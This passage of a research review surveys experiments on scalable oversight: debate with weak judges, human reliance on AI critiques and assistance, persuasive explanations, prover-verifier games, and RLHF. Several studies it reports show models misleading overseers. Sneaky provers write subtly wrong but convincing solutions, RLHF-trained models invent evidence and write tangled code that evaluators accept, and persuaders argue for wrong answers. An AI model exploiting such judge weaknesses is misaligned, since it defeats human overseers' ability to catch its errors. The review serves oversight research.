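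The content of the feedback mattered. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback and about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% and about 86%. Accuracy without detailed feedback was so high on GPQA partly because the questions are multiple choice and the solver had ten attempts. An effect reward is therefore a better measure of a critique's content on tasks where the solver cannot reach the answer by guessing.

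These figures cannot show how much harm criticism does, because the solver received feedback only on wrong answers and kept the right ones. The solvers date from early 2025 or before, so newer models may use feedback better. But *Seq@K* (2026), which tests models over several rounds of feedback, found the same kind of failure. Some revisions changed parts of an answer that the feedback had not questioned. Others addressed every point but still failed because they broke something that had been right.

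Chang and Geng found that about half of the errors their critic detected stayed uncorrected. GPT-4o sometimes agreed with the criticism, for example by writing that it now saw the trap, and then repeated the wrong answer. A reward based on a critique's effect on the answer gives no credit for a true critique in such a case, although an overseer could have used it to reject the answer.

### Judges that check and judges that summarize

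For oversight, the most important reader of a critique is one weaker than the model being judged. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this case on 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution to each problem, and a copy of it acted as critic, deciding for itself whether to agree and giving reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was a form of consultancy, in which the solver defended its own answer and there was no critic.

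The table shows how many percentage points debate added to the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain from debate (95% interval) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
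| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three pairs and made no detectable difference to the other two. Where it helped, it mainly led the judges to accept fewer wrong answers, and they rejected few additional right ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Each of these three judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches at least 94% of the time.

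The 14-point gain on code is probably an overestimate. The judge's original instructions were to distrust the solver's defense and work through its own example, which lowered its score in consultancy. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points, and the paper treats this as the more robust estimate for that pair. The researchers did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains might shrink as well.

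According to the paper, debate helps only when the critic classifies answers better than the unaided judge and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of accepting them as testimony. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate of checking fell from 82% to 31%. If checking always exposed a false alarm, that drop would raise the penalty needed to deter one from about a fifth of the value of a win to more than twice that value.

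The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment never paired a good critic with a credulous judge. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. In the first code pair, the critic's verdicts were wrong on 10.7% of answers, and the judge's verdicts after the debate were wrong on 12.1%. A judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. The judge's checking would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead, which these critics were not.

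Two of the printed debates show more directly what checking can do. In the successful one, the program had to construct a tree, a branching diagram in which each point except the root hangs from one other point. It was given the number of points, n, and a target, s. Each point has a count, which includes that point and everything below it, and the counts must add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when every other point hangs directly from the root. The program set the minimum at n instead, so it accepted some impossible targets.

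Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the task and one trivial case, filled in a table of check marks, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued from the 2n − 1 minimum. The judge worked out the minimum itself, tested n = 3 and s = 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program. It was right to check, because the critic's first assessment had treated n = 2 and s = 2 as a possible request, although the minimum for n = 2 is 3.

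In the failed debate, the program printed 4 when the input n was 0, and the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to this input but said that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table stating that the program had a special case for n = 0 and would print 1. The program had no such case, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence. Running the code once would have shown that the program was wrong and that the critic had misreported its output.

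Telling a judge to be more skeptical does not reliably fix this. Under the original instructions, the Qwen judge once rejected a correct program that both the solver and the critic had called correct. The judge cited a bug that a line in the program already prevented.

In their forum post about the work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommend an audit before anyone uses debate on a new kind of task:

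1. Take a small sample of the task with known answers, and measure whether the critic classifies them better than the judge does alone.
2. Run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims or only paraphrases them.

Elasky and colleagues expect that more rounds of debate will not help if either test fails. They describe the first condition as a good explanation of their own five pairs, not an established law. They do not know whether it holds for work such as research proposals, where no program can check the answer, or whether training on better verdicts leads to better models. Claude Opus alone labeled which judges had checked, and nobody compared its labels with a person's.

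The audit takes few resources and would have flagged both failures. But it depends on good labels, and even labels for code can be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports quality problems in 57% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming problems. In an earlier experiment on that set, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate and 30% without one. The researchers blame faulty tests and ambiguous tasks. An audit of an untrained critic may also become invalid once someone trains that critic to win. Reading transcripts of ordinary debates might not reveal a judge that copies a good critic, so a stricter audit could plant false objections, much as Ming and colleagues did with solvers.

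### What a change of answer says about the critique

Solvers sometimes change their answers when a critique is wrong, so a change is weak evidence that the critique was right. Figures from Ming and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. When a critic used stock phrases to reject all of GPT-4o's answers on ARC-Challenge, about 2 in every 100 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The critic was mistaken in about nine out of ten of these changes. With the conversational critic, about 17 in every 100 of Gemma's answers on GPQA became right and 13 became wrong, so the critic was correct in more than half of these changes. Both critics called every answer wrong, which means their verdicts contained no information. The results differ largely because Gemma started with many more wrong answers.

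GPT-4o gave up about 63% of its wrong answers and 24% of its right ones. The difference must have come from GPT-4o, since the critic used the same stock phrases in both cases. A change can therefore indicate the solver's uncertainty about an answer, which might be useful to an overseer, but the critic doesn't provide that information.

Comparing a revision made with feedback to one made without it helps show how much of the improvement came from the feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested two models on faulty responses from real conversations. The larger model fixed 70% of the problems when asked only to improve the response, and 89% when it also saw the feedback. The smaller model fixed 26% without the feedback and 53% with it. The feedback helped both models, but most of the larger model's successes with feedback, and about half of the smaller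 one's, might have happened without it.

A placebo critique is a stricter comparison, because it also accounts for the effect of receiving something that looks like a critique. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) gave three small coding models either evidence from running their code or a matching list of generic diagnostic remarks, and the remarks did not work as well as the evidence. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) draws the general rule that if a critique works no better than a matching placebo without its content, the improvement should not be attributed to the content. A designer could build this into an effect reward by crediting the critic only for improvement beyond what the placebo achieves.

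A critic would no longer receive such a reward for vague encouragement to try again, but could still receive it for a false claim specific enough to direct the solver to the right part of the answer. To rule that out, someone has to check the claim itself.

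## Experiments on people judging with AI critiques and other assistance

Experiments test whether people check the claims in a critique, and whether checking leads them to the right verdict. Several also measure over-reliance, which means following wrong advice from an AI when one would have done better alone.

### Finding more flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary of one aspect of a passage. Each passage had three summaries: one written by a model, one written by a labeler in good faith, and one in which the same labeler hid a flaw. Some of the labelers looking for flaws worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques by a model and could adopt any of them with a click.

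The labelers who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws, most of them minor, and took only slightly longer. They edited 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% without critiques, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. There was no answer key for the ratings, so it is unclear whether the lower ones were more accurate.

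The sabotaged summaries allow a better test, because their writers had recorded the hidden flaw. Labelers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers also judged 71% of the flaws reported with critiques to be valid, and 73% of those reported without. But labelers with critiques reported more flaws. The number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. The labelers did not have to accept or reject the summaries, so the experiment cannot show how they would have weighed the extra valid flaws against the extra invalid ones.

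Saunders and colleagues also asked how much of what a model can detect ends up in its critiques. They compared three abilities of the same model: writing a good answer, telling whether an answer contains a flaw (discrimination), and describing the flaw so that a person can see it. They had trained the model on all three tasks together, so differences in training data could not explain a poor critique. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear sign that critiques were catching up with discrimination. The models' critiques apparently still left out relevant knowledge. Kenton and colleagues' critic similarly had trouble conveying its knowledge to a judge model.

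By their definition, a model closes this gap when it can write understandable critiques of answers it can tell are flawed and can't write convincing critiques of sound ones. Training a critic to persuade could improve its critiques of flawed answers but also make its critiques of sound ones more convincing.

### CriticGPT and the cost of thoroughness

McAleese and colleagues trained a model to predict contractors' ratings of critiques and used its predictions as CriticGPT's reward. To make the inserted bugs hard to find, they asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

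CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors reviewing the code alone. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT produced by itself. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The contractors also sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

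CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, but less often than ChatGPT. More thorough critiques had more false alarms, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. To control this trade-off, the researchers sampled 28 critiques for each program, scored each one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for every passage of code it commented on, and kept the one with the highest score. A larger bonus gave more complete critiques with more false claims. The researchers do not know which setting would help human graders most.

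The most encouraging result came from contractors who started with CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit or delete its comments or add new ones. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. These critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, but had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

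However, every program in these tests contained a known bug, so the results cannot show how often CriticGPT would lead someone to reject sound code. In a test that came closer to this question, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

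This difference could come partly from the critic selecting which answers to send for review, which is useful, and partly from contractors lowering their ratings because of the critiques. McAleese and colleagues raise a related concern that critics could remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce new ones.

### Deferring to the model

In another early result, Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. This seemed to show that people could oversee a model by talking to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts and suggest that part of the improvement came simply from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

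Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 55. The model gets 75 right, including 45 of the 60 the person doesn't know. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, they score 85, higher than either scores alone, without evaluating any of the model's answers. But if a better model also knows everything the person knows, the same strategy gives the model's score and catches none of its errors.

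In the transcripts on factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where people had too little time to read the story and so could rarely know the answer themselves.

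Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In the first, with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly and people who chatted with it answered 69%. The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. It recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions with two options each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants went through these steps:

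1. They stated how likely they thought each option was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their checking of that answer.
3. They revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final estimate.

The guided group answered 73% of the questions correctly and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were 75% correct, so researching each question for 20 minutes was no more accurate than copying them.

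On the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants' confidence in its answer rose after they read it and rose again after they did their own research. Many wrote that they had become surer the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. But a layperson who searches for 20 minutes may find nothing against a wrong legal argument because the objection is hard to find.

Whatever they believed beforehand, the ideal reader in the formal argument would on average lose confidence in false answers after seeing new evidence, because evidence against an answer turns up more often when the answer is false. The participants instead became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. There were only twelve of these, so a few unusually misleading search results could explain some of the rise. The participants did show some judgment, since their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right.

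The guiding questions were the part of the experiment most like a critique, and they were not very good. Experts thought that about 39% of those written for the twelve wrong answers would help a non-expert find the right answer. The same model wrote both the answers and the questions for checking them, so it may have focused on the wrong things both times. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a better critic could do.

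### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They propose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They tested this with 32 college graduates, most of whom worked full time labeling data, on difficult multiple-choice questions in math and English. The participants answered some questions alone. For others, they saw two answers by an AI model, sometimes with two critiques of the answers, and sometimes also with two critiques of those critiques. The table gives the percentage of questions they got right, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

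| Test and model | AI's first answers | People alone | With AI answers | With critiques | With critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 7 billion parameters | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Math, 72 billion | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7 billion | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72 billion | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Wen and colleagues compare people's accuracy at each stage with the accuracy of the AI output they had just read. The people were more accurate in ten of the twelve comparisons, which is evidence that people can improve on a model that outperforms them.

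It is weaker evidence about critiques, because most of the improvement over working alone came from seeing the AI's answers. The percentages suggest that each test had 64 questions. If so, adding critiques raised the number of correct answers by two, one and five in the first three rows, and lowered it by two in the last. The researchers also removed questions that the model always or never got right. This excluded the questions it consistently gets wrong, where its answers and critiques are least likely to give the reader any hint of the error.

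### Evidence without a verdict

Reading an AI's conclusion can make people less likely to notice its errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether withholding the conclusion helps. People judged whether sentences written by the Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

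The researchers also asked the fact-checker for a verdict 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, which are the ones where a human check would be most useful, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time.

Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, then judged low-confidence sentences. One group saw none of the fact-checker's output, and the others saw different parts of it. The main results for the 280 sentences were as follows.

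- People who saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the verdict was right, with about 85% accuracy. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone.
- Seeing the verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also made people significantly worse when the verdict was wrong.
- People who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the hidden verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%.

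Showing only the evidence was the one form of assistance that helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. It was also the only one that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences. Presenting opposing arguments side by side neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because the text was so long that people ignored it.

Jain and colleagues used the fact-checker's verdict on most sentences and a majority vote of people with evidence on the 280 uncertain ones. This combination was 91.3% accurate, higher than the fact-checker or people achieved alone. The figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences and some of the people had practiced in earlier rounds.

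The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, the accuracy of unassisted individuals on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences, evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made people less accurate overall.

These results favor critiques that give readers something to check and let them draw their own conclusions, like the failing input in the `average` example. But the fact-checker had no incentive to choose quotations that would sway anyone. A critic rewarded for persuasion could mislead with real quotations, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does with true results.

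### Accuracy where the model is wrong

The largest of these experiments shows that average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks resembled work that overseers might do, such as spotting unsafe plans, deceptive answers and factual errors. Three people judged each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

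One form of assistance used Claude Sonnet to suggest up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. People saw the answers in random order, without learning which one the model preferred. The other used Gemini to split the question into smaller parts, fill in the ones it was confident about and leave the rest to the person. The table compares groups with and without each kind of assistance. The last two columns split the questions by whether the assisting model had answered them correctly on its own.

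| Assistance | All questions | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Divided questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

With assistance, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell by about 15 points. This is the most important result in the table for oversight, because a person who checks an AI's work can improve it only where the AI is wrong. Sonnet got about 35 of every 100 questions wrong. People correctly answered 13 of those without assistance and only 7 with it. Even a perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answer and the people's would therefore be right about 72% of the time with assistance, down from 78% without it.

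The improvement on questions the model got right has some value, because people reject less good work. But an overseer could get all of that benefit by accepting every answer. Accuracy would then be 100% where the model is right and zero where it is wrong. With Sonnet, this would give 65.3% overall, which is higher than any group in the table. Higher average accuracy can therefore mean that people are overseeing the model less.

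This becomes harder to notice as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, a 15-point drop in people's accuracy on its errors lowers their overall accuracy by only 0.75 points, which even a small gain on its correct answers would hide. Missed errors also matter more if people's judgments are used to train the model, since training then rewards those errors.

When judging plans for AI agents, people correctly identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without assistance, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with divided questions. With assistance, their accuracy on safe plans rose, so they approved more safe and unsafe plans alike.

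Offering alternatives did not prevent over-reliance. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also suggested the right one, people who picked one of its suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of deceptive answers and 16% of the time on a set about emotional intelligence. Picking at random from the three suggestions would have been right 33% of the time. People could not see the ranking, so they were presumably drawn to the wrong answer that Sonnet ranked first because either the answer or the reason given for it looked plausible.

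But the causes are uncertain. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not confirm that they had assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of assistance used a different model. On two of the eight sets, the comparison models could search the web but the models supplying the assistance could not. The results also varied a lot between sets. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while suggested answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions.

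### Persuasive explanations

One way to find out why people follow wrong advice is to keep the advice the same and vary the explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 320 people, who predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They all saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it.

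More persuasive explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, though the researchers had expected them to reduce it. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase with the mildly persuasive explanation was less certain, and the extremely persuasive one had less effect, perhaps because people found it exaggerated.

Following the AI more often did not make people more accurate, apparently because they followed its wrong predictions more often as well as its right ones. In some conditions, the increase was larger for the wrong predictions. Cai and colleagues found much the same with judge models. Even neutral explanations had this effect, so a designer who only filters out pushy language would miss much of the problem.

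This experiment may also underestimate over-reliance in practice. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to notice that GPT-4o was often wrong. An overseer checking work that nobody else can grade does not get this feedback.

### Arguing for an assigned answer

Almost none of the assistants in these experiments were trained with an effect reward. Most had learned from human examples or ratings, or were general-purpose models following instructions. The experiments therefore show how people respond to ordinary assistance, including human habits that a critic could learn to exploit if it were rewarded for swaying its reader. Some experiments on debate with human judges come closer to training with an effect reward. So do some on prover-verifier games, in which a model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

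In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) approximated such a critic by telling a model which answer to argue for. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions and could earn money for correct answers. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to be convincing. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

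People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The paid human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% or lowering it to 62.4%. In a second experiment with different questions, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% or lowered it to 57.8%.

Claude's skill in persuasion thus helped people when it argued for the right answer and harmed them when it didn't. If it argued for the right answer half the time, average accuracy would be about 69%, slightly below what people achieved alone. Assuming that people responded the same way whatever the mix, Claude would have to argue for the right answer at least 55% of the time to be of any use. A critic that is usually right would easily exceed that threshold. But its benefit would come from how often it is right,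 and when it is wrong, greater skill would make the overseer's verdict worse.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. They also learned over time, becoming about 1.6 percentage points less likely with each further question to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, with no clear decline when it argued for a right one. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it had followed its advice 72.6% of the time before that and followed it 60.5% of the time afterward.

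These people could become more skeptical because they sometimes knew the answer and could see that Claude was wrong. In scalable oversight, the overseer often can't answer the question alone, so they would have fewer chances to learn when to distrust the critic. Mixing in some tasks with known answers would give them more chances, as long as the critic behaves the same way on those tasks as on the rest.

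## Studies that check whether arguments chosen with models also serve people

The persuaders in the previous section only followed instructions to argue for an assigned answer. A critic trained to persuade would usually learn from model readers, in the hope that the results carry over to people. A few studies check whether they do. Some train a model on another model's reactions and then show people what it writes, while others give people and models the same arguments. Most of the texts in these studies defend an answer instead of criticizing one, so they provide only indirect evidence about critics.

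### Solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and were largely unintelligible late in training. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

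Their remedy was a prover-verifier game. The solver (their "prover") writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The judge models in the debate experiments stayed frozen, but here the verifier learns too. The game runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the starting solver and from earlier rounds.
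2. The solver trains against this verifier in two roles, which its instructions assign at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training set, and both models start again from their original weights.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far the verifier's score is above the average for the same problem and role. A helpful solution that scores 0.7 above average earns 0.7 if it is correct and −0.7 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs reverse. Any solution that scores below average earns −1. An answer key therefore determines which solutions should convince the verifier, and training on sneaky solutions helps the verifier learn to catch tricks.

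The sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and ended in a guess. A later one answered a problem in which two roommates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. Its only error was to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and put each roommate's share at $100 instead of $75.

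In the main human study, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgments, again with 45 seconds for each. Over successive rounds, they judged the helpful role's solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written math, and many more of them were correct. The game therefore avoided most of the loss of clarity that training for correctness alone had caused.

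People judged sneaky solutions less accurately as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot study behind this result potentially flawed. It had only ten contractors, who got a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. The true decline was steeper than measured if they improved with practice, and shallower if they got tired or bored.

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well the results carried over from the verifier to people. Solutions that were clearer to the verifier were also clearer to people, and errors that the verifier missed were harder for people to find. A critic trained on model readers may therefore learn to be clearer to people too. But if a small model resembles a hurried person closely enough for that to happen, a critic that learns to fool the model may also fool the person.

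### What the answer key adds

One variant of the game has no roles and rewards the solver only for the verifier's score, not for matching an answer key. This is the closest match to a critic rewarded for swaying a judge. The verifier still learned from labeled solutions between rounds and generally became harder to fool. But convincing the verifier was apparently not enough to make solutions clearer to people, who judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately than those from earlier ones. This evidence comes from the same flawed pilot, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

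The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's compute. With a ten-thousandth, the solver's writing degenerated. For example, when a problem asked for the age of a girl's father, the solver wrote several sentences about useful notation and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the solver, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they cannot rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

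If the same holds for critics, a judge model much stronger than the overseer will accept critiques the overseer cannot follow, so a developer can't just use the strongest judge available. The DeepMind debate experiments are evidence against using a weak judge, because weakening the judge there encouraged bluffing. The two results can both be true if a weak judge is safe only when it has had practice against deliberate deception, which the weakened DeepMind judge had not.

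Under another version of the reward, helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into recognizably different styles, and a very small model could tell them apart from surface features. Kirchner and colleagues think that a verifier trained on such examples learns to recognize the style instead of checking the math, and would then fail to catch a wrong solution written in the helpful style.

The problems are also easy enough that an adult can solve most of them in a few minutes without help, so the time limit stands in for the difficulty an overseer would face with work beyond their ability. Every stage of the successful version requires the correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky solver could at least help train critics by supplying subtly flawed work, which would replace some of the bugs contractors inserted by hand for CriticGPT.

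### Separating the solving from the explaining

Training a model to write clear solutions made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracy of about 60% with the prover-verifier game and 80% with training for correctness alone. They instead train a solver only for correctness and then keep it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites each of the solver's solutions into a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

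Kim and Lee prove a theorem about the outcome of this game. The verifier commits to a way of scoring, the translators respond as well as they can, and the game is in equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing. The theorem states that this happens exactly when three conditions hold:

- **Faithfulness:** the translation always gives the solver's final answer.
- **Completeness:** the verifier accepts every translation whose answer is right.
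- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every text that gives a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

This guarantee is strong for verdicts but weak for explanations. Faithfulness covers only the final answer, so the translator may replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument. The theorem also allows the verifier to be any function, including one that has every correct answer built in. Such a verifier could check only the final line, and all three conditions would hold even if the rest of the translation were gibberish. In practice, the translator is under pressure to explain because the verifier can't judge the final answer without the reasoning. The theorem does not cover verifiers with limited ability, such as human overseers.

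In the experiment, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models served as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model served as verifier. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translations were right on 56.9%. The solver in an ordinary prover-verifier game was right on only 22.3%, though part of that gap may be because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The translations became shorter and better organized, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

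Their training reward also has a weakness that matters for oversight. When the solver is wrong, an overseer would want the translation to make the error easy to see, but the reward is highest when the translation makes the wrong answer slightly more convincing than average. A translation that the verifier finds less convincing than average earns −2, while one above average loses only its normalized score, which cannot exceed about 1.7 in a group of four.

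A developer could train one model to reach accurate verdicts and another to explain them. This division could suit critics better than solvers, since the DeepMind critic learned to judge solutions but struggled to convince a judge of its verdicts. The explaining model would still need a reward that tracks what a person understands, and Kim and Lee's verifier is only a proxy for that.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

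Prover-verifier games use an answer key to tie persuasion to correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without one. (This is a different Wen from the one who tested critiques of critiques.) In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's ratings or from a model that predicts them.

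The researchers trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and to argue for its choice. A reward model trained on human judgments scored the arguments. The researchers ran this experiment twice, training the reward model once on judgments of similar arguments and once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They trained another model to write programs for problems from the APPS dataset. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

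People then judged each model's work from before and after training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The columns on wrong answers include only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | All verdicts wrong before | All verdicts wrong after |
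|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward on QuALITY and by 18.3 on APPS, while the models hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, people judged answers less accurately than chance. People were no less careful than before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

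The trained models had learned what these readers tended to miss. On QuALITY, their arguments contradicted themselves less often and used invented evidence that looked more relevant. One reader accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. On APPS, the wrong programs didn't contain the errors that students look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and often passed every test the students thought of. In one case, a tangled program passed 26.8% of the official tests, but its reviewer accepted it as correct. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, and its reviewer quickly found the fault because the code was clearly laid out.

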